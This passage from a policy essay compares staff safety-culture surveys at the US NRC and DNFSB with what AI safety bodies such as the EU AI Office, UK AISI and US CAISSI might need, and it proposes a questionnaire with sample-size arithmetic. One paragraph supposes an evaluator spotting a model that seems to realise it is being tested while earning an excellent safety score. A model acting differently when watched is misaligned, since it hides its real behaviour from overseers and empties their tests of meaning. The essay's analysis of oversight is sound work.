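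The results for shutdowns and impurities are more persuasive than the one for allegations. Unhappy workers may both rate their employer poorly in a survey and complain to the NRC, but their mood is unlikely to cause impurities in the water. Still, a series of emergency shutdowns could worsen workers' views of safety, rather than a poor safety culture causing the shutdowns. The 2011 results help somewhat to address this because the survey came first, but a badly run plant may have trouble in both years. Morrow and colleagues therefore make no claim about causes.

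Studies in other industries have found links of a similar size. Morrow and colleagues cite reviews in which better scores went with fewer accidents and injuries (correlations of −.22 to −.39). Scores correlated more strongly with workers' own reports of how safely they behaved (.43 to .61), perhaps partly because the same people answered both sets of questions. One five-year study found that safety climate affected workers' motivation and behaviour but did not predict the next year's accident rate.

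Some questions were much less useful than others. Statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" averaged 6.54 out of 7, and these scores had little connection with most measures of performance. People tend to think well of their own attitude to safety. NRC staff also rate their own unit's work highly, and those scores may be similarly uninformative.

### Why the plant results do not carry over to a regulator

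Morrow and colleagues could compare 63 sites that do the same job under the same rules, but the NRC is a single agency, which the OIG has surveyed seven times. Comparing nuclear regulators in different countries would give more cases, but those regulators also differ in their laws, budgets and reactors, and few are likely to have asked their staff the same questions.

A good result is also harder to define for a regulator than for a plant. A plant with many inspection findings is probably doing badly, but a regulator may record many findings because its inspectors are diligent or because the plants it inspects are badly run. A regulator captured by industry may record very few.

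A regulator's effect on safety is also indirect. A control room operator who ignores a procedure can cause a shutdown the same day, but an NRC reviewer who keeps quiet about a concern does harm only if the defect is real, the company also misses it, and nobody else at the agency catches it. Major accidents are so rare that a regulator could have a poor culture for decades without one. One could also happen through bad luck under a regulator with a good culture.

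The OIG could still study the steps between the regulator's culture and safety. In its second Davis-Besse inquiry, it traced a warning from the inspector who reported it to the manager who failed to pass it on. It could do the same for a few dozen problems that later proved serious, measure how long each took to reach someone who could act, and check whether warnings moved more slowly in offices with low survey scores. The number of cases would be small, but the results would be closer to evidence about safety than another comparison between sets of opinions.

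### The Nuclear Energy Agency's principles

International guidance assumes that a regulator's culture matters. Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Safety Culture of an Effective Nuclear Regulatory Body* (2016) sets out five principles:

- Leaders at every level show that safety comes first.
- All staff are personally responsible for setting a standard of safe behaviour.
- The culture promotes safety, cooperation and open communication.
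- The regulator works systematically and looks at safety as a whole.
- People at every level keep learning, improving and assessing themselves.

The guidance also describes how a regulator can affect safety by shaping the culture of the plants. For example, if inspectors care only whether the paperwork is complete, a company may put its best people on paperwork and stop looking for problems on its own. This is plausible, but the guidance is based on discussions among senior regulators, a 2015 workshop and existing documents, and it does not measure the effect. Its claim that every one of the principles is necessary also rests on the judgement of experienced officials rather than a test.

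Some of its advice is specific enough to check. It recommends that a manager who overrules an employee take responsibility and explain why, that anyone who raises a safety concern hear how it was resolved, and that staff have a formal way to disagree, such as non-concurrence. The NRC did fairly well by these standards when it consulted the three dissenters over Davis-Besse, but badly when it took a year to write down its reasons.

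According to the booklet, regulators needed better ways to assess their own culture. The Nuclear Energy Agency set up a working group on the subject in 2017, which produced *Methods for Assessing and Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Regulatory Body* (2021). *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024), also from the agency, covers how regulators and the companies they oversee affect each other. Under the 2016 guidance, self-assessment should be a regular part of management, not only something done when outside reviewers are coming. The OIG's survey is more independent than such self-assessment but has been much less regular.

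## Would a safety regulator of AI need the same scrutiny?

A safety regulator of AI would probably need the same scrutiny, because much would depend on its staff speaking up, and outsiders would struggle to tell if they didn't. This argument relies on an analogy with nuclear and aviation regulators, not on evidence from AI bodies. Most public bodies that examine advanced AI today cannot regulate anyone, and for some of them this lack of power is a bigger problem than their culture. A survey would also have to work differently in a body of 150 people than at the NRC, which invited 2,802 employees to take its survey in 2020.

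### The bodies that oversee frontier AI

The EU AI Office is the clearest example of a regulator of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The European Commission set it up in January 2024, and according to the OECD it supervises these models and assesses their systemic risks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* traces the Office's enforcement powers to Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act. Under those articles, the Commission can demand documents from a company, evaluate its model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

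The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Not all of the office's staff work on enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, and that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027.

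The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but has no regulatory power. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its staff at roughly 100, but the total is probably higher, because AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

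The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include testing models under voluntary agreements and helping industry write voluntary standards, but not enforcement. NIST says that by May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has to listen to it. AISI has more than three times as many staff, so CAISSI may have only a few dozen people.

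President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) describes it as four senior officials who will coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the government's proper role in overseeing AI. The group is not a regulator, though it could recommend creating one.

### Why staff would matter at an AI regulator

The opinions of an AI regulator's staff deserve scrutiny if the regulator relies on their judgement to notice dangers, if it depends on the companies it oversees, if politicians want it to hurry, and if outsiders cannot easily see its mistakes. There is some evidence for each condition, but the evidence varies between countries.

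Testing an AI model takes a lot of judgement. IFP, a US think tank, describes evaluators reading through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor says there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, act in the real world. His example is an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a huge mistake on the way, which a check of the final booking would miss.

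Suppose an evaluator reads a passage in which a model seems to have realised that it is being tested. The model's safety score is excellent, the report is due the next day, and nobody else has read the passage. If she says nothing, or her team leader tells her not to complicate things, the regulator will record a good result that may mean very little. Her position is much like that of the NRC inspector with the failing pump, except that an odd passage in a long transcript may not leave as plain a record as a failed pump test.

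The testing bodies also depend on the companies. AISI's researchers receive no information about how leading models are trained, according to The New York Times, and CAISI tests American models only under agreements that the companies can decline. An evaluator may worry that her team will lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. Any such worry has not stopped AISI from finding serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. The EU AI Office can demand access, so its staff have less reason to worry.

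All of these bodies recruit from the same small pool of people as the AI companies. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions a recruit from Google in the EU office's safety unit. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". Someone who plans to return to industry has a reason not to annoy a future employer. But she may also be the only person on staff who knows that employer's weak points, so banning such recruits could do more harm than good.

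The evidence of political pressure is strongest in the United States. CAISI's official duties include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual duty for a body that tests AI for safety. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said "the risk of not being first is high". In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns once worked for Anthropic, a leading AI company. Burns's successor resigned in July.

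In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Elected leaders are also entitled to direct a government office. But evaluators could learn which findings are unwelcome and stop looking for them.

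Two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press about these arrangements asked it to withhold their names so that current staff would not face repercussions. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that two people who know the centre thought its staff could suffer for what others said. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) also reports that the White House had removed civil service protections from around 8,000 federal employees, which makes them easier to dismiss, though it is unclear whether any work at CAISSI.

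The British government, by contrast, has raised AISI's funding, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. AISI staff might be pressured to produce alarming results rather than reassuring ones. A survey should therefore ask about pressure of any kind, not only pressure to go easy on companies.

Outsiders can see little of this work. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about similar reports. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes a July assessment by AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so the halt was not complete. He complains that CAISI no longer publishes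 its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have missed them, had less access or less time, or found some that the companies did not mention. Readers cannot tell which from the documents, but CAISI's staff probably could.

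A survey may not be the best way to find out what staff know. An auditor could instead trace a few warnings from the evaluator who raised them to the official who made the decision, as the OIG did after Davis-Besse. But an auditor can trace only warnings that somebody raised, while a survey can also reach people who kept quiet, so it is worth using both.

### Would legal powers matter more?

One objection is that a testing body's culture hardly matters if nobody has to act on its findings. The events around Mythos and Fable support this. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before the government's export controls took it offline, but that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders. The result would probably have been the same even if everyone at CAISI had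 felt free to speak.

The objection is largely right for CAISSI as it is now. Its staff would gain more from a permanent director, a mandate in law and permission to publish than from a questionnaire. Congress has discussed some of these changes. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre and let it license the private firms that audit AI models, though according to Transformer the bill has little chance of passing in this Congress.

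The objection is much weaker where a body has legal powers. If an engineer at the EU AI Office keeps quiet about a dangerous model, the Commission may fail to restrict a product it could have restricted. Legal powers therefore make it more important to know whether staff speak up. A survey can also reveal political interference if it includes questions about it. The NRC's questions were mostly about managers, so its questionnaire would have been poor at detecting such interference.

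Secrecy need not stop an AI safety regulator from publishing staff survey results. The regulator may have good reason to hide how its staff got a chatbot to explain a weapon, but it could publish the share of staff who fear retaliation without revealing such methods. Written comments are riskier to publish, because an evaluator may describe a particular model or weakness. The auditor could read those comments and leave them out of the published report.

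Managers could also manipulate the survey or ignore its results. If a director's bonus depends on the scores, she may hint to her staff that a bad result will hurt everyone, so the scores should not affect pay. It is harder to stop managers from ignoring the results, and the NRC cannot show that its own action plans made dissent safer. Requiring the agency to respond in public would help, although an agency determined to avoid change could meet this requirement with a letter that commits it to nothing.

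### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board shows that surveying a very small safety agency is possible. *Organizational 'culture' challenges remain at DNFSB, Inspector General finds* (Barber, 2023) describes the board as the federal agency that gives the Department of Energy outside safety advice. Its advisory role is closer to AISI's role than to the NRC's. The NRC's inspector general also oversees the board. When the Office of the Inspector General (2022) reviewed the board's challenges for fiscal year 2022, it had 103 staff, below the minimum of 110 that Congress had set.

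In spring 2015 the Office of the Inspector General had Towers Watson, then also the NRC's contractor, survey the board's culture and climate. A second survey followed, and the office published its report, *2021 DNFSB Safety Culture and Climate Survey*, in April 2021. So neither the board's size nor the sensitivity of its subject, the safety of defence nuclear sites, prevented the office from surveying the board and publishing a report.

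The NRC's 2015 survey led to no formal recommendations, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General's public entry for the board's 2015 results, *Culture and Climate Survey Executive Overview of Key Findings*, includes a formal recommendation that the board design and implement certain procedures. A survey of an AI regulator could therefore also lead to recommendations that an auditor tracks.

There is little sign that the surveys fixed the board's problems. Three years after the first one, the inspector general found that morale was still low and that the board's leaders had been unable to improve it (Leone, 2018, *Morale at DNFSB Low and Not Improving, Inspector General Says*). The inspector general ranked culture and climate first among the board's five challenges for fiscal year 2022, and culture again led the list for fiscal year 2024. Things might have been worse without the surveys,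 and the inspector general may have kept culture on the list partly because the surveys had drawn attention to it. Still, the board's experience suggests that similar surveys elsewhere would be more likely to identify problems than to fix them.

### What civil service surveys already cover

AI bodies may not need a new survey if their staff already answer the right questions in an existing one. CAISI's employees work for the federal government, so the government-wide FEVS may cover them. FEVS appears among the abbreviations in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, which suggests it covered even that small agency. The UK has a similar yearly survey of its civil service, and AISI's staff can presumably answer it because AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

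Readers would learn almost nothing about CAISI from these surveys' results for all of NIST, because a few dozen evaluators would barely move the average. The questions are also general, so an evaluator could honestly answer that she has enough information to do her job and likes her supervisor even if someone had just deleted a paragraph from her report.

FEVS also has an independence problem in this case. The Office of Personnel Management runs it, and that office's director, Scott Kupor, is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. There is no evidence that he would interfere, but a CAISSI employee might hesitate to tell his office that the White House was pressuring her.

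A separate survey could still include the FEVS question on whether employees can disclose a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal. The body could then compare its score with other agencies' scores, including the NRC's 75 per cent in 2017.

### A survey for a body of 150 people

An AI regulator might have 150 staff, about as many as the EU AI Office. Someone outside its management should commission its staff survey, for the same reason that the OIG runs the NRC's. In the United States this could be the Commerce Department's inspector general, in Britain the National Audit Office, and in the EU the European Court of Auditors. None is fully protected from political pressure (a president can dismiss an inspector general, for example), but all report to someone other than the head of the regulator.

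The questionnaire could be far shorter than the NRC's 80 items. It has no need to cover training or computer support, and it should ask about events as well as attitudes:

- In the past year, did you see a test result or safety concern that we should have acted on but did not?
- Did you raise it? If not, was that because of fear, doubt that it would help, lack of time or something else?
- Did anyone weaken or delay a finding for reasons other than the evidence? If so, did the pressure come from a company, a manager or a politician?
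- Did anyone treat you worse after you raised a concern?
- Would you file a formal objection to a decision that you thought unsafe?

The NRC's staff surveys had not asked the fourth question by the time of its reprisal study. The answer options should also separate "I don't know" from "I have no opinion", which the NRC combined in a single "?".

Small numbers cause most of the difficulty. The regulator might have seven teams, get replies from 76 per cent of its staff, as the NRC did in 2020, and not report separate results for any group with fewer than ten respondents.

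| Team | Staff | Replies | Own results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber testing | 25 | 19 | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry testing | 9 | 7 | No |
| Loss-of-control testing | 17 | 13 | Yes |
| Safeguards testing | 13 | 10 | Yes, just |
| Enforcement and legal | 29 | 22 | Yes |
| Policy | 21 | 16 | Yes |
| Operations | 36 | 27 | Yes |
| Total | 150 | 114 | Yes |

The threshold does not protect the biology team. If 71 of the 114 respondents would file a formal objection, and the results for the six larger teams add up to 69 out of 107, anyone can subtract to find that only two of the seven biologists would. Rounding to whole percentages does not help, because in groups this small readers can usually work out the exact number of people. At the NRC, many small groups may fall below the threshold at once, so subtraction would usually reveal only their combined result.

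The simplest remedy is to merge the biologists with the safeguards team before the survey opens, which gives one group with 17 replies. A problem confined to the biologists would then be harder to see, but the auditor could make up for this with confidential interviews, which could reach a large share of a staff of 150.

Reporting results by rank causes a similar problem. If the regulator has 12 managers and nine of them reply, it cannot publish their results. It must also withhold the results for everyone else, or readers could work out the managers' answers by subtraction. That would be a serious loss, because the gap between managers and staff was the most persistent finding of the NRC surveys. If counting team leaders as managers brings the total to 20, about 15 should reply at the same response rate, and the regulator can publish both groups' results.

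The statistics are weaker too. The NRC's fall from 69 to 62 per cent in willingness to file a DPO was easily significant, but with 114 replies in each round the same test would need a fall of about 12 points:

1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 114 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 114) ≈ 0.123

The respondents are three-quarters of the staff, and correcting for this cuts the figure to about six points if the people who did not reply resemble those who did. Nobody can check that from the replies. If 71 people say they would object and 36 do not answer, the true share of staff willing to object could be anywhere from 47 to 71 per cent. A 90 per cent response rate would shrink that range from 24 points to ten, so the regulator would do better to seek more replies than to refine the test.

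A seven-point fall among 114 people means that about eight of them gave a different answer. The auditor should find out why rather than argue about whether the fall is statistically significant. The auditor should also investigate rare but serious answers. If three people report that someone weakened a finding, that is under 3 per cent, which would look like an excellent score in a chart, but it could mean that three warnings about dangerous models were hidden. Because the survey is anonymous, the auditor could not ask those three for details, so the questionnaire should end with a separate, confidential way to contact the auditor.

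The auditor should publish the response rate and the results for the whole regulator, with favourable, unfavourable and "don't know" answers shown separately. It should also publish the results for the merged groups. The head of the regulator should then reply in writing to staff and the legislature within, say, 90 days. Specific failures, such as having no procedure for recording dissent, should lead to formal recommendations that stay open until the auditor is satisfied. If staff report pressure from politicians, the responsible minister or cabinet secretary should have to answer that part, because the head of the regulator may be unable to stop the pressure.

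It would be best to start surveying staff before the regulator grows. If the EU AI Office fills its about 40 new posts, more than a third of the people in its two main units for advanced AI will be newcomers. Without a survey of current staff, nobody could later tell whether a change in scores came from the work or from the new recruits.
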